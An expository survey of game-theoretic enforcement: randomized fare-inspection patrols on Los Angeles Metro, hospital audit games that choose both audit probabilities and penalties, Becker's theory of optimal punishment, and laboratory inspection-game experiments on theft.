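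Riders may also change their routes to avoid inspectors, which TRUSTS does not account for. *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks* (Correa, Harks and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an evader faces a 50 per cent chance of inspection on the first part of a trip. He can then take a direct train with certain inspection, or a detour with no inspectors and a delay worth $1 to him. The fine is $2. If he has to choose the whole route in advance, either choice costs $2 on average. If he can decide on the way, he takes the detour only if he has not been caught, since the fine includes a ticket for the rest of the trip. His average cost falls to $1.50. Correa and colleagues proved that finding the best inspection plan against riders who choose their routes is NP-hard.

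### Simulations with ridership data

Yin and colleagues tested TRUSTS on four lines, using real timetables and hourly counts of passengers getting on and off. They assumed one patrol team worked on each line and checked ten people a minute.

| Line | Daily riders | Revenue per rider, 4-hour patrol | Riders who prefer to evade, 7-hour patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 149,992 | $1.22 | 6.8% |
| Blue | 76,906 | $1.31 | 4.2% |
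| Green | 38,443 | $1.48 | 0.01% |
| Gold | 30,940 | $1.45 | 0.01% |

The defender can earn at most $1.50 per rider. Revenue per rider is lowest on the Red Line because it is the busiest. A team that checks ten people a minute for four hours reaches 2,400 riders, which is 1.6 per cent of the Red Line's daily total but 6 per cent of the Green Line's.

The low evasion rates in the last column depend on the definition Yin and colleagues used, which counted a rider as preferring evasion only if the expected fine was below $1.30. They classed riders who faced an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70 as indifferent, and 45 to 50 per cent of Red Line riders fell in this group. Many of these riders could stop buying tickets if they slightly underestimated the risk.

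The assumed speed of inspection was also optimistic. In the first two test patrols, on the Red Line in January 2012, officers made 851 checks in a little under eight hours, or about two a minute. At that speed, a four-hour patrol would reach only about 0.3 per cent of the line's riders. The officers cited 41 fare evaders and arrested three people for felonies.

In the model, everyone on a route evades the fare if inspection coverage is too low. Many real riders probably pay out of habit or honesty, whatever the odds of being inspected, so the simulated evasion rates are not forecasts.

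### When patrols are interrupted

A patrol that depends on catching particular trains is easily disrupted. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, report that interruptions affected four of five early trials, and that officers often abandoned the rest of the schedule. An officer who stopped to write a citation, for example, might miss the next train, and TRUSTS had no instructions for what to do then.

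The researchers rebuilt the program around a Markov decision process, a model that lists the actions available at each place and time and the probability of each result, including a delay. The new version still solves a linear program, but the solution covers situations that officers reach only by accident. Suppose that in the best plan, a team is at a certain station at 7:00 on 50 per cent of all days, riding north from there on 30 per cent of all days and staying on the other 20 per cent. A team at that station at 7:00, however it got there, should go north with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

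Officers carried the plan in a phone app. The program made the random choices beforehand, so a delayed officer only had to enter a location to get a new schedule starting there.

Delle Fave and colleagues simulated six teams patrolling the Red Line for three hours, this time with a more realistic three checks a minute. Without delays, 11.2 per cent of riders evaded the fare. The researchers then gave each inspection a 5 per cent chance of a ten-minute delay. Evasion barely rose when officers used the new program. With a fixed schedule, evasion reached 43.9 per cent if officers acted at random after a delay, and 74.3 per cent if they went back to base.

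Revenue fell much less than compliance. Even when officers went back to base, revenue was 73.5 per cent of what the new program earned. When coverage on a route falls from just above 1.5 per cent to just below it, every rider there stops buying tickets, but their expected fines nearly equal the fares they paid before.

### The field trial

In July and August 2013, the researchers and the sheriff's department tested the new program on the Blue Line for 21 weekdays. Each day, two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and, on the other ten, schedules made by choosing among the available actions with equal probability. The app could update either kind of schedule, and the officers did not know which kind they had.

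| | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Total patrol time | 855 minutes | 765 minutes |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Evaders caught per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings per 30 minutes | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations per 30 minutes | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Updates after delays | 18 | 16 |
| Updates by choice | 0 | 8 |

Officers with game-theoretic schedules caught 63 per cent more evaders in the same time than officers with random schedules. Delays averaged 12 minutes, and the frequent updates show that replanning was useful. One patrol ended after ten minutes because of two arrests. Officers could ask for a new schedule if they thought another location would be more productive. They did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules but never with the game-theoretic ones, so the random schedules did worse even with the help of the officers' own judgement.

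Almost all of the gain came from checking more people. About 16 per cent of the passengers checked were evading fares under either kind of schedule. One would expect this from the model when inspectors are very scarce. Even at the higher rate, two hours of checks reach only about 0.5 per cent of the Blue Line's riders, so inspectors raise revenue mostly by going where the crowds are. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the busiest places might have caught as many evaders, at least until riders noticed, but they did not have time to test this.

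The differences between the schedules were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the test treated each half-hour as an independent observation. Half-hours on the same day share a pair of officers and many other conditions, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

The trial measured detection, whereas TRUSTS is meant to deter fare evasion. Riders could hardly have learned the inspection probabilities from a few weeks of short patrols. Successful deterrence would also have lowered the number of detections, as with the weapons found at the airport checkpoints. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspectors, draws a similar distinction between uniforms, which deter evasion, and plain clothes, which make it easier to detect. Delle Fave and colleagues proposed a trial of about a year to see how riders would react, but noted that security agencies usually avoid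 long experiments. An and Tambe later described TRUSTS as still "being evaluated", unlike the systems in use at airports and ports.

### A fine that inspectors cannot set

Only authorities other than the sheriff's department could change the fine. LA Metro (2018), the transit agency, reports that its own Transit Court took over these cases from the criminal courts in March 2012. The agency set the fine at $75, below the state's limit of $250 for a first offence. Riders had previously faced more than $220 in fines and fees. The lower fine was easier for poorer riders to pay, but in the model it almost tripled the number of inspections needed.

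Most people never paid even the lower fine. In the 2014 fiscal year, the agency issued 82,892 citations, about nine-tenths of them for fare evasion, and received 10,324 payments totalling $719,920. That is less than $9 per citation. In the field trial, moreover, only about a third of the evaders whom officers caught received a citation. The rule c ≥ T/F gives very different thresholds depending on which penalty a rider expects:

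| Penalty if caught | Average cost to the evader | Coverage needed for a $1.50 fare |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier court fine and fees | $220 | 0.7% |
| Fine in the TRUSTS model | $100 | 1.5% |
| Transit Court fine | $75 | 2% |
| Average payment per citation | $8.69 | 17% |
| The same, if only a third of evaders get a citation | about $2.80 | about 53% |

The last two rows leave out the embarrassment and lost time of being caught, and riders may not know how rarely others pay. But the rows show that a defender who takes the punishment as given still has to find out what it is in practice. An error in that estimate can matter far more than a small improvement in the patrol schedule.

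Correa and colleagues also study operators who can change the fare. If coverage on a route is 1 per cent and the fine is $100, the expected fine is $1, so riders won't pay a $1.50 fare but will pay $1. Cutting the fare to $1 would lead every evader on that route to pay without reducing revenue, because evaders were already paying an average of $1 each in fines. But if the same fare applies everywhere, the operator loses 50 cents on each rider who would have paid the full price.

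Los Angeles has since relied more on barriers and on removing people from the system. Citations fell to 21,315 in the 2017 fiscal year, a decline that LA Metro attributes partly to locking station gates and giving more warnings. The agency began installing taller gates in 2025. Its *Metro Safety Tracker* lists 1,721 citations and 5,586 ejections for May 2026. An ejected rider loses time immediately, whether or not the agency could have collected a fine.

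## Hospital record audits and the choice of a punishment rate

The Los Angeles sheriff's department could choose which riders to check but not the fine for fare evasion. An employer that polices its own staff controls both the checks and the penalties. A hospital, for example, decides which uses of its patient records to audit and whether to warn, suspend or dismiss an employee who opened a record without good reason.

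Doctors, nurses and administrative staff have access to patient records because they need them for their work. Some of them look up a celebrity or a neighbour, and a few take information for medical identity theft. Hospitals could stop much of this by restricting access, but refusing a legitimate request can harm a patient, as Blocki, Christin and colleagues point out in *Regret Minimizing Audits* (2011). Hospitals therefore tend to allow access, keep a log and look for abuse afterwards. Under "break the glass" arrangements, staff can override a restriction in an emergency, knowing that an auditor may later ask why.

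Auditors cannot check the whole log by hand. Commercial tools use rules of thumb to flag suspicious entries, but they did not systematically rank the entries by risk, according to the *Audit* web page of SHARPS, a US research project on the security of health records.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) treats the problem as a security game in which the defender chooses a punishment as well as an inspection plan. Hospitals are the main example, but the model is also meant for banks, tax authorities and traffic police.

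### The punishment rate and its cost

The targets are uses of patient records. In the 2013 version, the hospital can audit one of them and the employee commits at most one violation. Each target has the usual four payoffs, which leave out any punishment by the hospital. The hospital also chooses a punishment rate, x, which is the penalty for an employee whom the auditors catch. If the hospital audits a target with probability c, a violation there gives the two players these expected payoffs:

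hospital: c × (payoff if audited) + (1 − c) × (payoff if unaudited) − ax

employee: c × (payoff if audited − x) + (1 − c) × (payoff if unaudited)

The employee loses x only if the auditors catch the violation. The hospital always loses ax, even if nobody breaks the rules, where a is a positive number that measures how much maintaining a harsh policy harms the hospital. Blocki and colleagues include this loss because a fearful atmosphere damages everyone's work. A hospital that often suspends people may also need to keep spare staff.

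The hospital audits at random but always applies the same penalty. Blocki and colleagues consider a fixed penalty natural because punishment should follow a consistent policy. The hospital announces both the audit probabilities and the penalty, and the employee responds to them.

In the model, an unaudited violation harms the hospital more than an audited one because someone outside the hospital, such as a journalist or a government agency, discovers it and the hospital's reputation suffers. The employee does not receive the punishment x in this case, although a real hospital would probably punish someone whose snooping had reached the newspapers. Any such consequence has to go into the employee's payoff from an unaudited violation.

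An employee can also leave the records alone. The model represents this choice as a dummy target with zero payoffs for both players and no punishment, but the hospital still loses ax.

### Deterring every violation

Suppose that an employee is tempted by two records and the hospital can audit one of them.

| | Hospital, audited | Hospital, unaudited | Employee, audited | Employee, unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
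| Record 1 | −2 | −10 | −x | 8 |
| Record 2 | −1 | −4 | −x | 2 |
| No violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let c₁ and c₂ be the audit probabilities. Opening record 1 is worth 8(1 − c₁) − xc₁ to the employee, or 8 − (8 + x)c₁. This is zero or less when c₁ is at least 8/(8 + x). In the same way, the employee gains nothing from record 2 when c₂ is at least 2/(2 + x). With one audit, the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the hospital can deter both violations only if

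8/(8 + x) + 2/(2 + x) ≤ 1

Multiplying out gives x² ≥ 16, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 4. The audit probabilities are then 8/12 = 2/3 for record 1 and 2/6 = 1/3 for record 2. More generally, if a caught employee gains nothing from either of two violations, the penalty must be at least the square root of the product of the gains from committing them undetected.

With no penalty, the hospital would have to audit both records every time. The penalty makes up for auditing only one.

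Full deterrence may not be the best policy, because a penalty of 4 lowers the hospital's payoff by 4a. The next table shows what the hospital can achieve at other penalties when a is 0.5. At penalties below 4, the hospital's best plan makes the two records equally attractive to the employee, as in the basic game, and the employee then chooses record 2, which is better for the hospital.

| Penalty x | Audit probability, record 1 | Employee's payoff | Violation | Hospital's payoff before ax | Hospital's payoff |
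|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | record 2 | −3.40 | −3.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | record 2 | −3.25 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | record 2 | −3.14 | −4.14 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.44 | record 2 | −3.06 | −4.56 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 | none | 0 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0 | none | 0 | −2.50 |

A mild penalty is worse for the hospital than none. It lets the hospital move a few audits from record 1 to record 2, where the violation takes place, but the hospital gains less from this than it loses from the harsher policy. Its payoff falls towards −5 as the penalty approaches 4. At 4, the employee stops violating the rules and the payoff jumps to −2.

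This makes the best penalty hard to find by a simple search. Suppose that penalties can go up to 10 and the hospital uses a binary search, which tests the middle of the range, checks which direction improves the payoff and discards the other half. At 5, a slightly lower penalty is better, so the search keeps the range from 0 to 5. At 2.5, a lower penalty is better again, so the search discards everything above 2.5, including the best penalty. It ends at zero, with a payoff of −3.4 instead of −2.

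At a penalty of exactly 4, the employee is indifferent between committing both violations and committing neither, and the hospital is relying on the employee to choose neither. Raising the penalty to 4.1 makes both violations strictly unattractive and lowers the hospital's payoff by only another 0.05. A mistake about the employee's motives is more serious. If record 1 is worth 9 to the employee, the employee still gains by opening it at a penalty of 4, and the hospital's payoff falls to −6.67. With the same audits and a penalty of 5, the hospital would deter violations worth up to 10 at record 1 and 2.5 at record 2, and its payoff would be −2.5.

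The plan also requires the hospital to keep auditing when the audits find nothing, which takes the commitment that the basic game assumes.

Blocki and colleagues scale the penalty so that x lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the harshest punishment. If the harshest punishment in the example were 10, dividing the penalty and every payoff by 10 would change the answer to 0.4 and leave a unchanged. If labour law or a union contract capped the penalty at 3 on the original scale, one audit could not deter both violations, and the best penalty would be zero.

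### All or nothing

In the example, the hospital gets −4a with full deterrence and −3.4 with no penalty. It should therefore choose a penalty of 4 if a is below 0.85 and none if a is above 0.85. A penalty between 0 and 4 is not the best choice for any value of a.

Economists have found similar jumps in theories of law enforcement, and Rasmusen (1995) credits Louis Kaplow with an explanation. A higher penalty deters some people but raises the cost of punishing those it fails to deter, so the best penalty is sometimes zero and sometimes the maximum. The cost in the audit game has the same effect, although it does not depend on how many people the hospital punishes. The hospital bears the cost of a penalty of 3 and still suffers a violation.

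A small change in circumstances can therefore change the policy completely. If suspending a doctor disrupts a hospital more than suspending a nurse, *a* is higher for doctors. If *a* is 0.5 for nurses and 1 for doctors, the hospital in the example would set a penalty of 4 for nurses and none for doctors for identical violations. Some health organisations do punish doctors and nurses differently for the same violation, and the same research group offered an explanation in an earlier, more detailed model.

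They also used that model to predict the effects of government audits and of laws that make organisations disclose data breaches. The example suggests that a disclosure law could deter the employee indirectly, by giving the hospital a reason to punish violations. If the law doubles the hospital's loss from unaudited violations, to 20 and 8, the hospital's best payoff without a penalty falls to −5.6, so full deterrence is now worthwhile for any a up to 1.4.

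### Becker and the maximum fine

Blocki and colleagues took the idea of choosing inspections and punishments together from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. He proposed that it minimise

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, which depends on the probability of conviction, p, and the punishment, f. D is the harm from the offences minus the offenders' gains, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the social cost of the punishments, because pO offenders each receive a punishment f, and each unit of punishment has a social cost of b. For fines, b is about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is more than 1, because society pays for the guards and buildings on top of what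 the prisoner loses.

If offenders care only about the average punishment, pf, this formula implies that society should make the fine as large as possible and catch almost nobody. A fine of $1,000 with a 5 per cent chance of conviction deters offenders as well as a fine of $100 with a 50 per cent chance, but requires only one-tenth as many convictions. A still larger fine would require even fewer. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), an article in an economics dictionary, presents this conclusion as a standard result, and much of the later research explains why it fails.

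Becker gave several reasons not to rely on rare but severe punishment. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh. Society may also dislike punishing a few unlucky offenders savagely while the rest go free. And offenders may not care only about the average punishment. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the punishment. In his theory, this means offenders like risk, so making punishment harsher but less likely would increase crime.

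Polinsky and Shavell stress the opposite case, in which offenders dislike risk. A small chance of losing everything then hurts them far more than paying the average fine for certain would, and in this kind of analysis that harm counts against the policy. They also discuss marginal deterrence, which means giving offenders a reason to choose the less harmful of two crimes. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has no legal reason to spare the victim. Their earlier article, *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991), showed that when wealth varies, the best fine may be less than most people's entire wealth. The risk of mistaken accusations is another reason to limit punishments.

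None of these reasons applies in the audit game, where the employee is indifferent to risk, the auditors make no mistakes, and every violation carries the same penalty. Only the term *ax* keeps the hospital from choosing the harshest punishment available.

Blocki and colleagues cite Becker for a similar account of the cost of punishment, but Becker's cost, bpfO, arises only when society punishes someone, so a threat that deters everyone costs nothing. The hospital bears the cost ax for the threat itself, even if it punishes no one. In their second paper, Blocki and colleagues also consider a cost that the hospital bears only when it punishes someone, such as the expense of replacing a dismissed employee. If this were the only cost in the example, the hospital would get 0 at a penalty of 4 and at any higher penalty, so the hospital would have no reason in the model to stop at 4.

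Becker's enforcers can also save money by catching fewer people, whereas the audit game fixes the number of audits. To show what happens in the example if the hospital chooses that number too, the next table gives the smallest penalty that deters both violations for different average numbers of audits. The last column assumes each audit costs the hospital 3.

| Audits | Penalty needed | Cost of the penalty (a = 0.5) | Total cost |
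|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 93.3 | 46.6 | 46.9 |

If a were zero, the last row would have the lowest total, 0.3, and even fewer audits with an even larger penalty would reduce the total further. This is the maximum-fine result. With a at 0.5, the row with one audit and a moderate penalty has the lowest total. The best choice depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured.

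The two theories also differ on the purpose of enforcement. Becker counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, so some offences are worth allowing. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if p is fixed and a fine costs nothing to impose, the best fine is the harm divided by p. For an offence that does $10 of harm and has a one in four chance of detection, the best fine is $40. The expected fine then equals the harm, and people commit the offence only when they gain more than others lose. The hospital, by contrast, gives no weight to an employee's gain from reading a celebrity's file.

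### Why larger games are hard to solve

With more records, the hospital could start with the method from the basic game, which solves one optimization problem for each record the employee might choose. In a security game, each problem is a linear program. Here the constraints are quadratic because the employee's payoff contains the product of two unknowns, x and an audit probability.

They are also non-convex, so a plan halfway between two acceptable plans may not be acceptable. Suppose the hospital in the example wants record 1 to be among the employee's best choices. It can audit record 1 with probability 0.8 if there is no penalty, or 2/3 if the penalty is 4. Halfway between these plans, the penalty is 2 and the audit probability is 0.733. Record 1 is then worth 0.67 to the employee and record 2 is worth 0.93, so the employee prefers record 2. Standard methods for convex problems therefore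 do not work here.

If x is fixed, each step becomes a linear program again. But a binary search over x can fail, even without the sudden jump in the example, because the defender's best payoff can have several peaks as x varies. Blocki and colleagues found such a curve in a case with seven targets, one auditor and a = 0.01, assuming an attack on the seventh target.

Trying many evenly spaced values of x also works, but each additional decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as many values. The error is also proportional to a, so the steps must be very small when a is large.

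### From audit probabilities to polynomials

The 2013 method relies on a property of the best plan, in which the hospital expects the employee to choose a particular record. Every other record is either exactly as attractive to the employee or is never audited, apart from some special cases that the method checks separately. If the hospital were auditing another record more than it needed to, it could do better by moving part of that effort to the record where it expects the violation. The constraint for an equally attractive record is "tight", meaning that its two sides are equal.

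Which records the hospital must audit depends on the penalty. Suppose the example had a third record worth 0.5 to the employee. With no penalty, the first two records are worth 1.6 each under the best plan, so the employee would prefer them to the third and the hospital could leave it unaudited. With a penalty of 3, the first two are worth only 0.44 each, so the hospital would have to audit the third as well.

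The unaudited records are always the ones that would be worth least to the employee if nobody audited them. The method therefore sorts the records by this value and tries each cut-off between the audited and unaudited groups. With 20 other records, it checks about 20 cases instead of about a million ways of dividing them.

Within each case, the tight constraints express every audit probability in terms of x and the audit probability of the chosen record. Because the probabilities add up to 1, that last probability is a function of x as well. The whole problem then has one unknown. In the example, if the employee had to commit one of the two violations and chose record 2, its audit probability would be (2 + x)/(10 + 2x) and the hospital's payoff would be

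−4 + 3(2 + x)/(10 + 2x) − ax

This curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is when (10 + 2x)² = 18/a. If a is 0.1, x is 3√5 − 5, or about 1.71. If a is 0.5, the equation has no positive solution, so the best penalty is x = 0, the lower end of the range.

With more records, the condition for zero slope is a polynomial equation of higher degree. The method finds its roots numerically, discards any that break the other constraints, checks the ends of the range and compares the results. If the hospital wants the employee to commit no violation, the calculation is simpler because it only has to find the smallest penalty that deters every violation.

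The best penalty can be an irrational number, like 3√5 − 5, which a computer cannot write out in full. Blocki and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns a plan whose payoff is within ε of the best possible, where ε is a margin of error the user chooses. For n targets and inputs of K binary digits, the time for each assumed violation grows no faster than n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε). This makes the algorithm a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Each extra decimal place of accuracy adds only a fixed amount of work, because the time depends on the logarithm of 1/ε.

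The number of records, n, affects the running time more. By this formula, doubling n could multiply the time by 32. There is an exact method for games whose best penalty is a rational number, but the bound on its running time grows with the thirteenth power of n. The margin of error covers only the calculation. If the hospital misjudges what a record is worth to an employee, a plan accurate to six decimal places can still fail, as the example with a gain of 9 instead of 8 showed.

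### Several auditors with different remits

A hospital usually has more than one auditor, and they may not all be able to check the same things. A manager may review only direct subordinates, and a finance specialist may not be qualified to judge a privacy violation. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues 2014, published at a conference in 2015) extended the model to these cases, though each auditor can still check only one target.

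The obvious way to write this problem is as a table with a separate probability for every pair of auditor and record. As with the airport's dogs, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem can be used to turn the table into a random draw of real assignments. But the table may be very large. If ten auditors can all check the same 20 records, it has 200 entries.

Blocki and colleagues replaced the auditor-record pairs with one audit probability per record and limited the totals of those probabilities. For any group of auditors, the probabilities for the records that only they can check cannot add up to more than the number of auditors in the group. With 10 auditors and 20 records, the 200 entries become 20 probabilities that total at most 10.

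These limits are clearly necessary. To prove that they are also sufficient, Blocki and colleagues first showed that every permitted plan is a mixture of simpler plans in which each record is either always or never audited. Each simpler plan is possible if every selected record can have its own auditor. By Hall's theorem, this can fail only if some group of selected records has fewer eligible auditors than records, which the limits rule out.

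If the auditors' remits overlap in complicated ways, the number of limits can grow exponentially with the number of auditors. Blocki and colleagues argue that this should be rare in practice. Hospitals can group similar records, with celebrities in one group and ordinary patients in another, and treat all records in a group alike. Where managers check only their own subordinates, the remits do not overlap. In these cases the number of limits stays manageable, and so does the running time of the new version of the polynomial method.

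The researchers did not test that version. They used the simpler approach of trying 200 evenly spaced values of x, now arguing that nobody knows the payoffs precisely enough to need a more exact answer. They ran it on games with random payoffs, with and without the new limits, and divided the auditors into groups with separate sets of targets.

| Game | Targets | Auditors | Minutes with the limits | Minutes without |
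|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 100 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Audit | 200 | 100 | 81 | 234 |
| Security | 3,000 | 500 | 28 | about 8,500 |
| Security | 5,000 | 1,000 | 119 | about 110,000 |

Blocki and colleagues summarise these results as a speedup of up to three times for audit games and more than 100 times for security games. They estimated the two longest times, about six days and 76 days, by stopping the runs after 12 hours and extrapolating from the share of the work completed. The larger speedups therefore assume that the rest of the work would have gone at the same pace, although the gap is so wide that a moderate error would not change the conclusion. The security games also had many more targets, so the table does not show that the limits help more in security games than in audit games of the same size.

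A program called ORIGAMI can solve security games with a million targets, far more than any game in this test has. But it works only with the coverage probabilities, so it may return a plan that no assignment of auditors can produce.

### A separate penalty for each violation

With a single penalty, the hospital punishes someone who looks up a colleague's address as severely as someone who sells a patient's history. In the same paper, Blocki and colleagues let the hospital set a different penalty for each target, and each penalty has its own cost.

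Suppose that staff accept harsh punishment for opening record 1 but resent it for record 2, so each unit of penalty costs the hospital 0.1 for record 1 and 0.4 for record 2. A uniform penalty of 4 would cost 2, as before. The hospital can deter both violations at the lowest total cost, 1.6, by setting a penalty of 8 for record 1 and 2 for record 2 and auditing each record half the time. It relies more on punishment for record 1, where each unit of penalty costs less, and more on audits for record 2.

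These penalties also rise with the seriousness of the violation, as marginal deterrence requires, but only because of the costs in the example. If a unit of penalty cost 0.25 for each record, the best penalties would both be 4. The employee in the model chooses one violation and weighs its gain against its own penalty. The model therefore captures the choice between a lesser and a greater offence, but not the choice of an employee who has already broken one rule and is deciding whether to break another.

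To solve this version, Blocki and colleagues try many values for the audit probability of the record where they expect the violation. Once that probability is fixed, each remaining constraint sets a minimum for the product of a record's audit probability and a quantity that rises with the record's penalty. The pairs of numbers that meet such a minimum form a convex set, so a standard solver can handle the rest.

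They also proved that if the best plan leads to a violation, the penalty for that violation is zero. Punishing it would harm the hospital somewhat and would only push the employee towards records that the hospital cares about more. This makes sense for steering a single employee whose motives the hospital knows. But if it were a written policy, the staff would know which rule they could break without punishment, and few hospitals could defend that.

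### Does the audit game generalise security games?

Blocki and colleagues called the audit game a "natural generalization" of a standard security game. *Audit Games* (2014), a doctoral dissertation on the same research, makes the stronger claim that the audit game generalises a model already in use.

The 2013 claim is correct for the simplest kind of security game. Fixing x at zero removes the penalty and its cost, leaving a game with one guard who can protect any single target. The extension does the same for several guards with different abilities, as long as each guard protects one target.

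The programs used at airports and ports had features that the audit game lacks, such as several types of attacker, tours of two or more flights and attackers who make mistakes. Blocki and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the wider family of security games could express much more than their model. They listed three extensions: schedules, attackers who strike several targets and defenders with a budget. They warned that each would raise difficult algorithmic questions. The 2014 paper did not add schedules.

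Schedules would be useful in a hospital, because an auditor who reviews everything an employee did in one day checks dozens of uses at once. They would also make the best plan harder to find. Finding it is NP-hard in security games where one guard can cover three or more targets together. An audit game with such schedules would be at least as hard, because when *a* is very large, the best penalty is zero and the game becomes an ordinary security game.

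Assuming one violator and one violation is probably a more serious limitation for hospitals than for airports. An airport may face one attack in many years, whereas a hospital has hundreds or thousands of employees who open records every day. These employees have different motives, but the same penalty has to apply to all of them.

### Use in hospitals

No hospital is known to have used the audit game. According to the SHARPS project page, the project's models needed more work before practical use. The page also says the researchers had talked about developing commercial audit software for health care with a new company, founded by people from the group behind the Los Angeles airport program. The published tests all measured computing time on random payoffs, not whether employees opened fewer records.

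To use the model, a hospital would have to estimate the parameter *a* and put a number on what each violation is worth to its staff. In their own experiments, the researchers simply set *a* to 0.01. Blocki and colleagues had developed a different method in 2011 for hospitals that know nothing about their employees' motives. It adjusts the audits over time and aims for low regret, meaning that the hospital's total losses are not much greater than they would have been under the best plan in hindsight. However, it cannot be used to determine how large a penalty would deter someone.

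Punishment is also less adjustable than the model assumes. A hospital can warn, suspend or dismiss someone, but it may have no penalty exactly twice as bad as a warning. Some later research on auditing returned to a fixed penalty. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), for example, optimizes only how auditors divide their time among types of alert.

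## Experiments on penalties when the inspector cannot commit

The hospital in the audit game announces its audit plan and keeps to it even when the audits find nothing. An inspector who instead decides each day whether to inspect has no reason to inspect someone who is sure to comply. When the inspector cannot commit to a plan, a harsher penalty may reduce inspections without changing the number of violations.

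### The inspection game

The simplest inspection game has one inspector and one possible violator, who choose at the same time. Suppose the violator gains 5 from a violation and the penalty for being caught is 25. An inspection costs the inspector 5, and catching a violation earns her 10. The table lists the violator's payoff first.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −20, 5 | 5, 0 |
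| Comply | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If she always inspects, he complies, and she would do better to stop. If she never inspects, he violates, and she would do better to start. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. If she inspects with probability c, a violation is worth 5 − 25c to him, so he is indifferent when c is 20 per cent. If he violates with probability v, an inspection is worth 10v − 5 to her, so she is indifferent when v is 50 per cent.

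Doubling the penalty to 50 makes a violation worth 5 − 50c, where c is the inspection rate, so the inspection rate halves to 10 per cent. The violation rate stays at 50 per cent because it depends only on the inspector's cost and reward. If violations became any rarer, inspections would lose money, the inspector would stop, and violations would become profitable again.

Raising the inspector's reward from 10 to 20, by contrast, would halve violations to 25 per cent and leave inspections at 20 per cent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which a change in one side's incentives affects only the other side's behaviour when each side tries to outsmart the other.

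The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the fallacy as treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability when it depends on one's own. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, make a similar criticism of Becker's theory of punishment. But in Becker's theory, society sets the chance of conviction as policy, which amounts to assuming that it can commit to that chance.

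### What commitment changes

Suppose the inspector commits to inspecting 21 per cent of the time. A violation is now worth 5 − 25 × 0.21 = −0.25, so the violator always complies. The inspection rate is only one percentage point higher than in the Nash equilibrium, but violations fall from 50 per cent to zero.

When the inspector can commit, the penalty matters too. If she can inspect only 15 per cent of the time, a violation is worth 1.25 to the violator at a penalty of 25 and −2.5 at a penalty of 50, so doubling the penalty stops violations. If she can inspect more often, a higher penalty lets her deter violations with fewer inspections. Without commitment, she responds to a higher penalty by inspecting less, which cancels the penalty's effect on the violator.

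With the payoffs in the table, however, the inspector has no reason to deter violations. If she commits to inspecting 21 per cent of the time, she loses 1.05 on average and never catches a violator, whereas her average payoff in the Nash equilibrium is zero. If she commits to 19 per cent instead, the violator always violates and she gains 0.95 on average from catching him. Committing to deterrence is worthwhile only if each violation itself harms her by more than about 2, whether or not she catches it. If the harm is 20, her average payoff is −10 without commitment and −1.05 with it. An agency that rewards its inspectors only for catches therefore gives them a reason to let violations continue.

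### Theft in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental test of the claim that harsher punishment reduces inspections rather than crime. Rauhut and Junker report two experiments at the University of Leipzig, in which 196 participants made 5,880 decisions. The participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then put them into new groups in each of 30 rounds. Each group had two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, who each watched one of them. Everyone kept the same role throughout.

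The payoffs were those in the table, except that the penalty was 6 in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. It rose after 15 rounds in the first experiment and fell at the same point in the second. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. After each round, thieves learned whether their inspector had inspected them, and inspectors learned whether their thief had stolen.

The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 round-by-round averages.

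| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Experiment 1, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Experiment 2, penalty 25 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Experiment 2, penalty 6 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty was higher, but the change was far smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, although in equilibrium it should have stayed the same. Both effects were statistically significant, and the effect on theft was larger.

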